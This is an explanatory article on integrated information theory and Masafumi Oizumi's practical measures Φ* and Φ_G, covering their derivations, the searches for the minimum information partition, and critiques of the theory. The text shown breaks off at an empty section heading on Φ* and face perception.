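# Masafumi Oizumi's practical measures of integrated information and the critiques of integrated information theory

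## What does integrated information theory ask one to compute?

Integrated information theory (IIT), introduced by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004, holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a causal whole that does more than the parts would do separately. The theory defines a measure of that degree, called integrated information and written Φ ("phi"), and a procedure for calculating it. The procedure applies in principle to any set of interacting units, from two logic gates to a human cortex, but nobody can run it in full on more than about a dozen units. This limit makes the theory harder to defend against critics who call it pseudoscience. Masafumi Oizumi, now at the University of Tokyo, helped to write the theory's third version and then designed substitutes for Φ that researchers can calculate from recorded brain activity.

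The definition of Φ has changed between versions 1.0 (2004), 2.0 (2008), 3.0 (2014) and 4.0 (2023) of the theory, so a value of Φ means little unless one knows which version it comes from.

### From experience to physical requirements

The theory's supporters want it to explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, and why consciousness fades early in sleep although the brain stays active. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), who set out version 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, also want it to cover cases where behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness: newborns, bats, patients who cannot communicate, and machines that answer questions well.

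IIT starts from experience, whereas neuroscientists usually start from brain activity and look for the kinds that accompany reports of experience. Its axioms are properties that, according to its proponents, belong to every conceivable experience. In the current wording, which Tononi and Boly (2025) lay out at length in *Integrated Information Theory*, an experience exists for itself, is specific, unitary and definite, and has structure. Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on the physical system. To exist physically, in the narrow sense used here, is to have cause–effect power, the capacity to affect things and to be affected by them.

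Experience is unified. Someone looking at a bedroom sees its left and right sides together, not in two separate experiences. IIT therefore requires that the system's units constrain their own past and future as one set, so that something is lost if the set is divided. Experience is also definite. The visual field, for example, has a border, so IIT requires a conscious system to consist of one particular set of units, no more and no fewer.

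Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe this translation as an inference to a good explanation that rests on further assumptions, among them that a world exists independently of experience. Because the translation is not a deduction, one could accept all five axioms and still reject the formula. The axioms are open to some doubt too. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, think well of the theory's ambition but consider definiteness a reasonable assumption rather than something introspection makes obvious.

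Oizumi has worked on both the strict theory and practical measures. The Oizumi Lab's profile page, *Masafumi Oizumi*, lists a stay in Tononi's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison from October 2011 to October 2013. The 2014 paper, with Oizumi and Larissa Albantakis as joint first authors, came out of that period. Oizumi was also a research fellow in Shun-ichi Amari's laboratory at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, until 2017, and a visitor in Naotsugu Tsuchiya's laboratory at Monash University in Australia from 2014 to 2016. Amari and Tsuchiya co-authored the work on the two measures that relax the theory, Φ* and geometric integrated information (Φ_G), both published in 2016. After two years at the company Araya, Oizumi moved to Tokyo in 2019.

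### The IIT 3.0 calculation

The 2014 paper works through a system of three logic gates, small enough to follow by hand. Gate A is an OR gate that reads B and C, so it switches on if either was on. Gate B is an AND gate that reads A and C. Gate C is an XOR gate that reads A and B and switches on if exactly one of them was on. All three update together at each time step. The paper analyzes the system when A is on and B and C are off, a state it writes as 100.

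The calculation begins with the **transition probability matrix**, a table that gives, for every state the system could be in, the probability of every state that could come next. One fills it in by intervention: put the system into each possible state and watch what follows, many times over if the system is noisy. Three on/off gates have eight states. From 100 the gates always go to 001, from 101 they go to 111, and so on. The table covers what the system would do from any starting point, including starting points it never reaches by itself. It also presupposes that the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one, and that the units do not influence one another within a single step:

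Pr(next state | present state) = the product, over all units, of Pr(unit's next state | present state)

The calculation also requires the system's current state, because IIT 3.0 assigns a value of Φ to a system in a particular state, not to its average behaviour. Units that are off can contribute to Φ, since being off also rules out some past and future states. The 2014 paper includes a network of four gates that has a positive Φ even though all four are off.

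Bayes' rule gives the probability of each past state given that A is on, but it needs a prior, the probability of each past state before one takes A into account. IIT uses the **maximum entropy prior**, which treats all past states as equally likely, so each of the eight states starts at 1/8. An OR gate cannot have switched on if B and C were both off, which rules out two of the eight states and raises the other six to 1/6 each. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), the paper that describes the standard software for the calculation, explains that IIT avoids observed frequencies because they would mix the causal effect of one step with influences from earlier steps and would favour states the system visits often. The drawback of the uniform prior is that a state the system never enters counts as much as one it occupies most of the time.

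The same reasoning applies to the future. With random inputs, gate B would switch on a quarter of the time, but if A is on, B switches on half the time. So A constrains the future of the system as well as its past.

In IIT 3.0, one repeats this for every subset of units, here A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC, to test whether each subset does anything that its parts do not. One cuts the subset's connections, replaces the lost signals with noise, and measures how far the probabilities shift. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that must be moved multiplied by the number of units whose state changes. All three gates together, in state 100, determine that the next state is 001. Under the least damaging cut, B instead comes on at random a quarter of the time. A quarter of the probability has moved by one unit, so the distance is 1/4. This score is called small φ. One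 finds the group of units over which a subset's φ is greatest, separately for causes and for effects, and keeps the lower of the two results. A subset with causes in the system but no effects on it therefore scores zero. In the example, only AC scores zero. The other six subsets, each with its probabilities and its φ, make up what IIT 3.0 calls a conceptual structure, which the theory identifies with the content of an experience.

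Φ comes from doing the same to the whole system. One cuts all the connections from one part to the rest, in that direction only, recalculates the entire conceptual structure, and measures how far it is from the original. Then one tries every other cut. The cut that makes the least difference is the minimum information partition, and Φ is the difference it makes. One takes the minimum because a system of two unconnected halves would seem integrated if the cut went through the middle of one half. For the three gates, the cut that makes the least difference removes the connections from A and B to C. It destroys four of the six concepts, and Φ is about 1.92.

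One then has to calculate Φ for every candidate set and keep the set with the highest value, because the theory allows only one of any group of overlapping sets to be conscious. In the 2014 paper, the three gates sit inside a network of six, and every set that includes any of the outer three has a Φ of zero, so ABC has the highest Φ. Strictly, the search should also cover every grain, meaning every choice of units, time step and unit states. The paper assumes that its gates and time steps are the best ones.

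Much of what the theory explains depends on this last search. Oizumi and colleagues show a network of six gates that splits into three pairs, despite having connections throughout, because each pair has more Φ than the whole. They suggest that the cerebellum, whose small modules work largely independently, may split up in a similar way. This is an analogy from six gates to billions of neurons, and they claim only that it is potentially consistent with the evidence.

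### Why feedforward systems score zero

In a feedforward system, signals travel from an input layer to an output layer and never come back. Its Φ is exactly zero, however intelligent its behaviour, because the cuts are one-directional. A cut that removes all connections from later layers to earlier ones has nothing to remove, so the matrix and the conceptual structure stay the same, and the distance between before and after is zero. Since Φ is the value at the least damaging cut, Φ is also zero. Mayner and colleagues prove more generally that Φ is zero whenever some unit in the network has no path, along the direction of the connections, to some other unit.

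The 2014 paper draws an analogy to an employee who transcribes a company's board meetings. The employee hears everything the board decides but cannot reply, and so is not part of the board.

Oizumi and colleagues build a recurrent network, one with loops, that has a Φ of 0.76 in the state they show, and a much bigger feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four time steps. According to IIT, the feedforward network is a "zombie" that behaves the same way without being conscious, so input–output behaviour cannot settle whether a system is conscious. Critics later used this result to argue against IIT in what they call the unfolding argument.

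### Why nobody can compute Φ for a brain

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the calculation. A system of n on/off units has 2ⁿ states. Three gates have 8, 20 units have about a million, and 302 units, the number of neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, have about 10⁹¹. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) points out that even 300 bits have more states than the universe has particles. The matrix has a row for each state, and the calculation must also go through every candidate set, every subset of each set, every group of units that a subset might constrain, and every cut. All of these numbers grow exponentially too.

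Mayner and colleagues put the running time of PyPhi, their software, at the order of n × 53ⁿ. They timed it on rings of noisy gates, using 32 processor cores:

| Gates in the ring | Time to find the set with the greatest Φ |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second |
| 5 | about 16 seconds |
| 7 | about 2 hours 45 minutes |

The practical limit is 10 to 12 units. Faster computers barely raise it, because at that rate of growth a machine 50 times as fast can handle only about one more unit. Shortcuts help a little. If PyPhi tries only the cuts that isolate a single unit, the seven-gate run drops to about 38 minutes and the result is an upper bound on the true Φ. Another shortcut is to ignore any new concepts that a cut creates, which is often accurate but gives no bound in either direction.

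Even with unlimited computing time, one would still need enough data to estimate the matrix. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, judge it nearly impossible to estimate a complete matrix for real neurons, because some states will not occur in any reasonable period of observation. Twenty neurons observed in steps of 50 milliseconds would need more than 14 hours to pass through each of their million states once, and one visit to a state is not enough to estimate a probability. Experimenters could in principle force the missing states by stimulating some neurons while silencing others. The paper calls this "technically extremely demanding", which seems an understatement for more than a handful of cells.

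The maximum entropy prior causes a separate problem with most brain recordings. It gives every state equal weight, which makes sense if the units are either on or off. But a voltage is continuous, and continuous quantities have no unique maximum entropy distribution. The distribution is flat if one fixes the range and a bell curve if one fixes the variance. Barrett and colleagues observe that firm limits on the range would remove the difficulty, but neither the voltage across a neuron's membrane nor the field potentials that electrodes pick up have such limits. They also argue that brain activity has memory at the scales researchers normally use, meaning that the next state depends on more than the present one. In that case, the formula has no unique output.

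The IIT 4.0 paper, whose sixteen authors do not include Oizumi, reworked the postulates, replaced the earth mover's distance with a measure called intrinsic difference, and added an explicit account of how the causes and effects of different subsets overlap. Φ became the sum of the φ values of all those causes, effects and overlaps. The paper kept the uniform prior and the interventional matrix, so both obstacles remained.

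Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, used PyPhi to calculate the exact IIT 4.0 value from neurons in the cortex of mice and rats. The mouse recordings held between 38 and 119 neurons per session. Onoda pooled these into four elements and counted an element as on if any of its neurons fired within a short window, which left only 16 possible states. Earlier studies typically used four or five elements. Onoda estimated the transition matrix from the activity recorded in the animals' brains rather than from interventions. Barrett and colleagues had written earlier in the year that nobody had computed the theory's quantities for any real physical system. Onoda's result would probably not count by their standard, because it describes a four-element summary of the tissue at grains the experimenter chose, and the theory requires a search over all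 grains.

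## What do Oizumi's measures compute, and where do they depart from IIT 3.0?

Onoda applied IIT's formula to a recording reduced to four elements, whereas Oizumi's measures change the formula and leave the recording intact. They do not start from the IIT 3.0 calculation, although Oizumi had recently helped to write it. In the 2016 journal version of the paper on Φ*, Oizumi and colleagues explain that they build on IIT 2.0 because its Φ is simpler and more feasible to calculate. Some of the difference between Φ* and IIT 3.0 therefore comes from this choice rather than from any difficulty with brain data.

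### Two limits on a measure of integration

In IIT 2.0, information is a matter of how much a system's present reveals about its past. Entropy, written H, is a measure of uncertainty. The **mutual information** I between past and present is the uncertainty about the past that disappears once one knows the present:

I = H(past) − H(past | present)

It is zero if past and present are unrelated. For a given partition, and averaged over the system's states, the Φ of IIT 2.0 is

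Φ = I(whole) − sum of I(each part)

with all past states equally likely. I(part) is what a part's present reveals about that same part's past.

Oizumi and colleagues draw two requirements from this formula. A measure of integrated information should never fall below 0, because the parts by themselves cannot provide more information than the whole. It should also never exceed I, because a system cannot lose more information than it has. IIT 2.0's Φ meets both requirements.

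Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, had already adapted Φ to recordings. They replaced the uniform prior with the frequencies at which states actually occur, averaged over states, and let the researcher choose the time lag between "past" and "present". But the change of prior has a side effect. One can also write the IIT 2.0 formula with entropies alone:

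Φ = sum of H(part's past | part's present) − H(past | present)

Under a uniform prior the parts' past states are independent, so their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole and the two formulas agree. In real data the parts are correlated, so the formulas give different values. The first formula becomes the measure Φ_I and the second becomes Φ_H, which the mathematician Nihat Ay had derived separately and called stochastic interaction. Φ_H exceeds Φ_I by the amount of correlation between the parts at a single moment.

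Φ_I and Φ_H each break one of the requirements. If two neurons always do the same thing, each carries the same information about the past, so Φ_I subtracts that information twice and comes out negative. Φ_H includes the correlation between parts at one moment, so it can be large even if the present state carries no information about the past.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, agree that "negative integration" makes little sense, but they consider Φ_I, which can be negative, a reasonable measure of net synergy, meaning whether the parts' information is more complementary than repetitive. The requirement that a measure not fall below zero therefore applies to measures of integration, and someone with a different purpose can drop it.

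### How Φ* works

To repair Φ_I, Oizumi and colleagues keep its first term, I, and replace the second with a quantity from communication theory. Suppose a sender picks a message from an agreed list, a noisy channel garbles it, and the receiver picks the message most likely to have produced what arrived. Mutual information is the limit on how much can get through without error, and reaching it requires the receiver to know the channel's true probabilities. In 1994 Neri Merhav and colleagues worked out the smaller amount, I*, that gets through when the receiver uses the wrong probabilities, which is called **mismatched decoding**.

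In Φ*, the system's past state plays the part of the message and its present state is what arrives. The wrong probabilities are those of a system whose parts ignore one another:

q(present | past) = the product, over all parts, of p(part's present | part's past)

Φ* = I − I*

Φ* is the information about the past that the imaginary decoder misses because it ignores the interactions. Calculating Φ* leaves the system itself intact, so the recorded activity still reflects every interaction.

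The formula for I* contains an adjustable exponent, β:

I*(β) = −Σ p(present) log [Σ p(past) q(present | past)^β] + Σ p(past, present) log q(present | past)^β

I* is the maximum of this expression over β, the exponent that controls how much weight the decoder gives to its evidence. For the two neurons that always do the same thing, the factorised decoder counts the same evidence twice because it treats them as independent. Setting β to 1/2 halves the weight of each neuron's evidence and corrects the error exactly, so the decoder loses no information and Φ* is 0.

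Φ* always lies between 0 and I. The upper limit holds because β can always be set to 0, where the decoder doesn't use its evidence and I* is 0, so the maximum of I* over β is never negative. The lower limit holds because no decoder does better than one with the true probabilities.

Oizumi and colleagues prove that with a maximum entropy prior, Φ* equals the Φ of IIT 2.0. A uniform distribution over the past states of the whole is a product of uniform distributions over the past states of the parts, so I*(β) splits into one term for each part. The expression peaks at β = 1, where it equals the sum of the parts' mutual information. Φ* is then the mutual information of the whole minus this sum, which is the IIT 2.0 formula. They therefore call Φ* a natural extension of Φ to observed frequencies. The proof concerns the state-averaged Φ for a given partition, and it does not bound the difference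 between the two quantities when some states are more frequent than others.

For on/off units, I* still requires sums over all 2ⁿ states. Oizumi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the signals follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. Means and covariances determine such a distribution completely. For 64 channels with steady statistics, the covariances come to about 6,200 numbers, whereas 64 on/off units would need a transition table with 2⁶⁴ rows. Mutual information then has a closed form:

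I = ½ log ( |Σ(past)| / |Σ(past | present)| )

Here Σ is a covariance matrix and the bars stand for its determinant, a single number that reflects the overall spread of the signals. I*(β) has a closed form too, but the 2016 paper prints it incorrectly. Mediano and colleagues derived a replacement and checked it by numerical integration. The original simulations match theirs, so the error seems to affect only the printed formula. Finding the best β still requires a search, which is quick because I*(β) has a single peak.

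### A system of two units

The paper compares the measures on a system of two units. At each step,

unit's next value = a × (sum of both units' present values) + noise

Here a is the strength of the connections, and c is the correlation between the two units' noise, as if some of it came from a common source. The paper plots its results as curves. The values below were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas, using the general definition of I* instead of the faulty Gaussian one. They are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

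| a | c | I | Φ_I | Φ_H | Φ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.51 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

For a = 0.4, I is 0.51 nats whatever the value of c. With uncorrelated noise, each unit's present carries 0.21 nats of information about its own past, which leaves 0.09 for Φ_I. At c = 0.4, each unit's present carries 0.33 nats, and the sum exceeds I, so Φ_I is negative. Φ* also falls, because a decoder loses less information by treating the units separately when they are more alike, but it cannot go below zero. The best β drops from 0.88 to 0.74 and would reach 1/2 if the units became identical. In the last row, there are no connections, not even from a unit to itself, so the present carries no information about the past, yet Φ_H is 0.83.

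The same failures occur in brain recordings. Oizumi and colleagues placed electrodes on the surface of monkeys' brains, combined neighbouring electrodes into 64 channels, and calculated the measures for an awake animal, treating each channel as a separate part. Φ_I was negative at short time lags. Φ_H stayed large at long lags even as I approached zero. Φ* stayed between 0 and I at every lag and peaked at about 20 milliseconds. The analysis supports the case against the older measures but does not test IIT, because the data came only from waking animals.

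### How Φ_G works

Φ_G replaces the decoder with a comparison between two systems. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, treat every possible joint distribution of past and present as a point in a space. The recorded system is one point, p. The **disconnected models** form a surface in that space. In such a model, each part's present depends on that part's own past and on no other part's past:

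q(part's present | whole past) = q(part's present | part's past), for every part

Φ_G is the distance from p to the nearest point on the surface, which one finds by projection, much as one drops a perpendicular from a point to a plane. The "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution describes data from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log (p/q)

Φ_G = the smallest D(p‖q) over all disconnected models q

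Oizumi explains the idea using a digital camera in an article for RIKEN, Alvarez (2016), *The geometry of consciousness is a multi-dimensional math trip*. A camera's photodiodes do not interact and would work the same way if they were disconnected from each other, whereas the brain's processing would change drastically if its parts were disconnected.

Severing different links in the same construction yields several older measures. Severing every link between past and present gives the mutual information I. Severing only the link from one unit to another gives the **transfer entropy**, the amount by which the first unit's past improves a prediction of the second unit beyond what all the other units' pasts provide. Φ_G comes from severing all links between different parts, and stochastic interaction, or Φ_H, comes from also removing any remaining correlation between the parts' present states.

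A model with no links between past and present also has no links between parts, so it lies on Φ_G's surface. The nearest point on that surface cannot be farther away than this model, so Φ_G cannot exceed I. Φ_H can exceed I because it allows fewer models, excluding those in which the parts' present states are correlated for reasons other than their own pasts.

Φ_G can't be computed by simply adding up transfer entropies, because the sum can be too large. Oizumi and colleagues give an example with two on/off units that both switch on if exactly one of them was on before. With all past states equally likely, the transfer entropy is 1 bit in each direction, or 2 bits in total, although the system's mutual information is only 1 bit. Φ_G, which measures the effect of severing both links together, is 1 bit.

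For Gaussian signals, Φ_G compares errors of prediction. One fits a linear model that predicts each channel from all channels, and another that predicts each part from itself alone:

Φ_G = ½ log ( |Σ(E′)| / |Σ(E)| )

where E is the error of the full model and E′ that of the best disconnected one. This links Φ_G to Granger causality, a standard method that tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. Finding the best disconnected model takes numerical optimisation over many variables, and Mediano and colleagues rate Φ_G as very hard to calculate compared with the other measures they tested.

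Φ* and Φ_G both respect the two limits but can still disagree. In the two-unit system with a = 0.4, Φ_G is about 0.21 nats for every value of c below 1, while Φ* shrinks towards zero as c rises. The units differ less as c rises, but the noise in their difference shrinks at the same rate, so the disconnected model's errors add as much to Φ_G as before. Mediano and colleagues count this against Φ_G because they think a good measure should approach zero as the units become copies of each other. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, nevertheless consider Φ_G the best candidate and the closest to IIT's original idea, because it removes only the influences between parts. This seems the better argument for a theory of causal power, since the connections are equally strong at every value of c. IIT 3.0 can't be used to decide between the two measures, because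 it does not allow correlated noise.

The disagreement is smaller in some larger networks. Mediano and colleagues ranked six networks of eight units, and both measures put a one-way ring first and a fully connected network last. The measures differed only in the order of two networks in between. Φ_G ranked the six exactly as plain mutual information did, so here it added nothing to that much simpler quantity. In random networks with fixed overall connection strength, Φ* was highest at an intermediate connection density, whereas Φ_G rose markedly as density increased.

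### What changes from IIT 3.0

The largest change from IIT 3.0 is that Oizumi's measures use observations of a system instead of interventions on it. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari write that they use "causal" only in a statistical sense, which need not mean physical causation. For example, when a camera films an object moving from left to right, the reading of one photodiode helps to predict the next reading of its neighbour. Φ_G estimated from these readings would be above zero, even though the photodiodes aren't connected. Intervening on them one by one would show that they don't affect each other.

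Observation can also miss causal power. A system that stays in one state throughout the recording has no entropy, so I, Φ* and Φ_G are all zero, whereas IIT 3.0 can give a positive Φ even to a system whose units are all off. Barrett and Seth describe this as a change from measuring a system's capacity to measuring a process in it. They accept that this means treating consciousness as a process, as William James did, and they think it challenges IIT's claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information.

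Unlike IIT 3.0's Φ, Φ* and Φ_G can be positive for feedforward systems. Suppose that unit 1 produces random noise and unit 2 receives half of unit 1's previous value plus equally strong noise of its own. Neither unit's present state carries information about its own past, so all of the system's mutual information, 0.11 nats, passes from unit 1 to unit 2, and Φ* and Φ_G both equal 0.11. IIT 3.0 gives zero because it cuts connections in one direction at a time, whereas Φ* and Φ_G ignore or sever both directions together. They therefore do not guarantee the zero value on which IIT bases its claim that feedforward systems are not conscious.

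IIT 3.0 also examines causes and effects separately and keeps the lower value. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and Oizumi and colleagues leave open how to treat the two directions separately with observed data. Mediano and colleagues proved that reversing time does not change Φ_G, but could not prove the same for Φ*.

Finally, each measure gives a single number, whereas IIT 3.0 also gives a conceptual structure. Researchers can recover some structure by calculating integrated information for many groups of channels. Alvarez reports that Oizumi, Tsuchiya and others compared the resulting patterns in neurosurgical patients who looked at faces, and found that they differed depending on whether the patient consciously saw the face. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, by Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), instead divides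 the number into modes of information storage, transfer and integration. Neither approach reproduces the conceptual structure of IIT 3.0.

| IIT 3.0 | Φ* and Φ_G | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, with all states equally likely | Statistics of observed activity | An ordinary recording is enough | Outside influences can look like interaction, and states that never occur count for nothing |
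| A value for the current state | An average over a stretch of time | Every moment of the recording improves the estimate | No value for a single moment, and the statistics must stay steady throughout |
| Separate causes and effects | One quantity that links past and present | A single calculation with limits of 0 and I | The cause–effect distinction disappears |
| A structure that is supposed to match an experience | One number | Easy comparison between conditions, such as waking and sleep | Nothing about the content of the experience |
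| Discrete units | Continuous signals as well, usually with a Gaussian assumption | Voltages need no conversion to on and off, and dozens of channels are feasible | The Gaussian assumption misses more complex dependence, and spiking activity often violates it |
| The grain at which Φ is highest | The grain the researcher chooses | No search over units and time steps | The value depends on the choice, and nothing identifies the conscious system |

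## Can the right partition be found, and how much depends on the grain?

Φ* can be calculated only for a chosen partition, and Oizumi and colleagues left that choice open in 2016. IIT requires the minimum information partition, the cut that loses the least information, and the direct way to find it is to try every cut. A system of n units can be divided into two parts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, or 7 for four units, 524,287 for 20 and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. The 2016 analysis of monkey recordings avoided the search by treating each of the 64 channels as a separate part.

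### Searching without trying every cut

Let f(S) be the information lost when one cuts a set of units S off from the rest. Some functions of this kind are **submodular**, which means that for any two sets S and T

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

In other words, adding a unit to a small set raises f at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In 1998 Maurice Queyranne published an algorithm that quickly finds the minimum of such a function, provided that f has the same value for a set as for everything outside it, which is always true for a cut into two parts.

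The algorithm starts with any unit and adds the others one by one, each time choosing the unit u for which f(group with u) − f(u alone) is lowest. Queyranne proved that the lowest-value cut separating the last two units added is the one that isolates the final unit. The algorithm records the value of that cut, merges the two units into one, and starts again. The best cut overall either separates those two units, in which case its value has been recorded, or keeps them together, in which case it can still be found after the merge. After n − 1 rounds, the lowest recorded value is the minimum. The number of evaluations of f grows roughly with n³ and is 2,679 for 20 units.

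Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) proved in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* that the mutual information between the parts is submodular, so the algorithm always finds the right cut for this measure. But this measure is the furthest from IIT's idea of integration, because it includes every correlation between the parts, whatever their source. In the two-unit example with no connections and a noise correlation of 0.9, it is 1.66 nats, whereas Φ* and Φ_G are both zero.

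Stochastic interaction (Φ_H), Φ_G and Φ* are not submodular, so the algorithm could miss their best cut. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017), Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi measured how often this happens for Φ_H and Φ_G. With 14 units, they checked the algorithm's answer against all 8,191 cuts. For larger systems, they compared it with the answer from a slower random search that works on a different principle.

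| Data | Units | Checked against | Φ_H | Φ_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly connected networks | 14 | Every cut | All correct | All correct |
| 200 networks made of two unconnected halves | 14 | Every cut | All correct | 97% correct |
| 100 random sets of channels from a monkey's cortex | 14 | Every cut | All correct | All correct |
| 80 simulated networks per measure | 50 for Φ_H, 20 for Φ_G | Random search | Same cut every time | Same cut every time |
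| 15 one-minute recordings from the monkey | 64 | Random search | Same cut every time | Not run, too slow |

The few errors were small. In each, the algorithm cut off a single unit and returned a slightly positive Φ_G, when the correct cut ran between the two halves and gave zero. This hardly matters for comparing Φ_G between waking and sleep, but it matters more for IIT, where a positive value means the halves form one system and zero means they are two.

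Timings on up to 60 units suggest that a search of 100 units would take about three minutes for Φ_H and more than two days for Φ_G, which needs a separate optimisation at every step. Trying every cut would take about 10²⁵ seconds. Kitazono and colleagues recommend repeating the accuracy checks on each new kind of data, because accuracy is not guaranteed. They did not test Φ*, so its users would have to run those checks from scratch.

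*Information integration in large brain networks* uses spectral clustering instead of optimisation algorithms, on the grounds that those are either too slow or tend to split one unit from all the others. Spectral clustering groups channels by their correlations before integrated information is calculated. It found the exact minimum in simulated networks of 14 to 16 oscillators, and good approximations in networks of 50 to 300 that the researchers had cut down the middle. However, a network cut this way is fairly easy to partition, and correlation may be a poor guide to integrated information in other systems.

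### Finding the most integrated sets

The minimum information partition gives the integration of one set of units, but IIT also requires finding the set with the most integration. Here a "complex" is a set that loses more information at its weakest cut than any larger set containing it loses at its own. With only 20 units, there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose a set and cut it in two.

*Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2020) reduced the search for complexes to a series of divisions. The method finds the weakest cut of the whole system, splits the system there, and repeats this on each part until only single units remain. A system of 20 units takes 19 searches, and only the sets encountered along the way can be complexes.

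The method works if the loss measure is monotonic, meaning that a cut through a larger set never loses less than the same cut through a smaller set inside it. Suppose a set straddles the weakest cut of the whole system. Dividing the set along that cut loses no more than dividing the whole system there, so the set's own weakest cut cannot lose more than the system's. The set is therefore not a complex and can be ignored. Mutual information between parts is monotonic, so the method is exact for that measure. In simulations the method handled several hundred units, and in monkey recordings it found complexes that stayed stable over time.

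*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) extends the search for complexes to up to about 900 electrodes. It calculates integration for each pair of electrodes and then searches the network of pairwise values. This method leaves out any interaction that requires three or more electrodes at once.

### Comparing unequal cuts

A fast search finds the partition that loses the least information, but that partition may not be the most natural division of the system. Cutting a system into more parts loses more information, so without a correction the minimum always falls on a cut into two. Among two-part cuts, an even split tends to lose more than a lopsided one. A single on/off unit can carry at most 1 bit at any moment, so cutting it off loses little information, even if it is as tightly connected as every other unit.

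IIT 2.0 corrected for this by dividing the loss by the product of the smallest part's entropy and the number of parts minus one. Suppose that cutting one unit off from a system of ten on/off units loses 0.5 bits, and cutting the system in half loses 2 bits. The divisors are 1 and 5 bits, so the scores become 0.5 and 0.4, and the even split now counts as the weakest link although it loses four times as much. IIT 3.0 dropped the correction, and IIT 4.0 introduced a different one. Oizumi and colleagues doubted that any theoretical principle determines which correction is best.

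The IIT 2.0 correction also fails for voltages. The entropy of a continuous signal can be negative, and its sign can depend on the unit of measurement. A Gaussian signal with a standard deviation of 50 microvolts has positive entropy in microvolts and negative entropy in millivolts. Changing the unit therefore changes the divisor but leaves Φ* the same. The correction also breaks submodularity, even for mutual information, so using it gives up the guarantee that made the fast search attractive.

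### One value or eighty-three

In IIT 3.0, even a complete search may not produce a single answer. One example is an AND gate and an OR gate that each take input from both gates, with both switched off. The AND gate's state constrains its own past, the OR gate's past and their joint past equally, with a φ of 1/6 in each case. The theory requires one of the three but does not determine which. Each comes with different probabilities, and Φ is a distance between sets of probabilities, so the choice affects Φ. The possible choices yield 83 values of Φ for this pair, including zero, so the same definition implies both that the pair is conscious and that it is not. The 2014 paper suggested keeping the largest of the tied groups, which settles this case but not that of three majority gates, each of which switches on if most of its three inputs were on.

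Φ* does not have this fault. For any one partition, I is a single number and I*(β) has a single peak. The two-gate system can be cut only one way, and its Φ* is 0.88 bits when all past states are equally likely. Larger systems can have several cuts that tie for the minimum, as Kitazono and colleagues acknowledge, but tied cuts have the same Φ*, so only the location of the weakest link is ambiguous.

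Normalisation brings some of the problem back. Researchers who normalise usually choose the cut with the lowest normalised score and then report the unnormalised Φ* for that cut. Two cuts can have the same normalised score but different values of Φ*. Exact ties are unlikely in a recording, but if two scores are close, a little noise in the data could switch the result from one value to the other.

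### Memory, lag and the size of a unit

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, raise the more basic objection that IIT 3.0 assumes a system without memory. If the next state also depends on the system's earlier states, the uniform prior doesn't help, because it covers only present states.

They illustrate this with a quantity that goes up or down by 1 at random at every step. A researcher records only whether it is above some threshold. If it is 1 above, it has an even chance of still being above the threshold at the next step. If it is 2 or more above, it is certain to stay above. The recorded state "above" therefore has no single probability of persisting. The researcher can't get one by averaging equally over all the positions above the threshold, because there are infinitely many and no probability distribution can make them all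 equally likely.

A defender of IIT could reply that real systems have limits. If there were only ten positions above the threshold, treating them as equally likely would give a probability of 0.95. But this probability depends on the hidden positions, so it is not a fact about the on/off unit alone. The reply also doesn't help with quantities such as a neuron's membrane voltage, which has no precise limits. Barrett and Mediano argue that because IIT takes the maximum of Φ over all grains, a single grain with memory is enough to leave Φ undefined for the whole system. They cite evidence of memory in brain activity at scales from ion channels to EEG. A defender could exclude such grains, but would need a reason that does not depend on an observer.

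Practical measures avoid the objection because they need only the joint statistics of two moments, which exist whether or not the system has memory. But those statistics must stay steady over time, and the researcher must choose the two moments. In the two-unit example with a = 0.4, increasing the lag from one step to two while keeping the connections the same lowers I, the upper bound on Φ*, from 0.51 to 0.26 nats. With uncorrelated noise, Φ* falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

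The choice of units can matter even more. If one electrode recorded only the sum of the two units, its signal would still contain all 0.51 nats of information about the past, because only the sum carries over from one step to the next in this example. But a single channel has no parts to separate, so there would be no integrated information to measure.

Researchers make these choices differently. *Integrated information theory reveals the potential role of the posterior parietal cortex* uses calcium signals averaged over 12 brain regions. The study with about 900 electrodes tries seven lags, from 1 to 64 milliseconds, and keeps the one that gives the highest value. This applies, on a small scale, IIT's rule that the right grain is the one with the most Φ.

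### Φ* and the sight of a face

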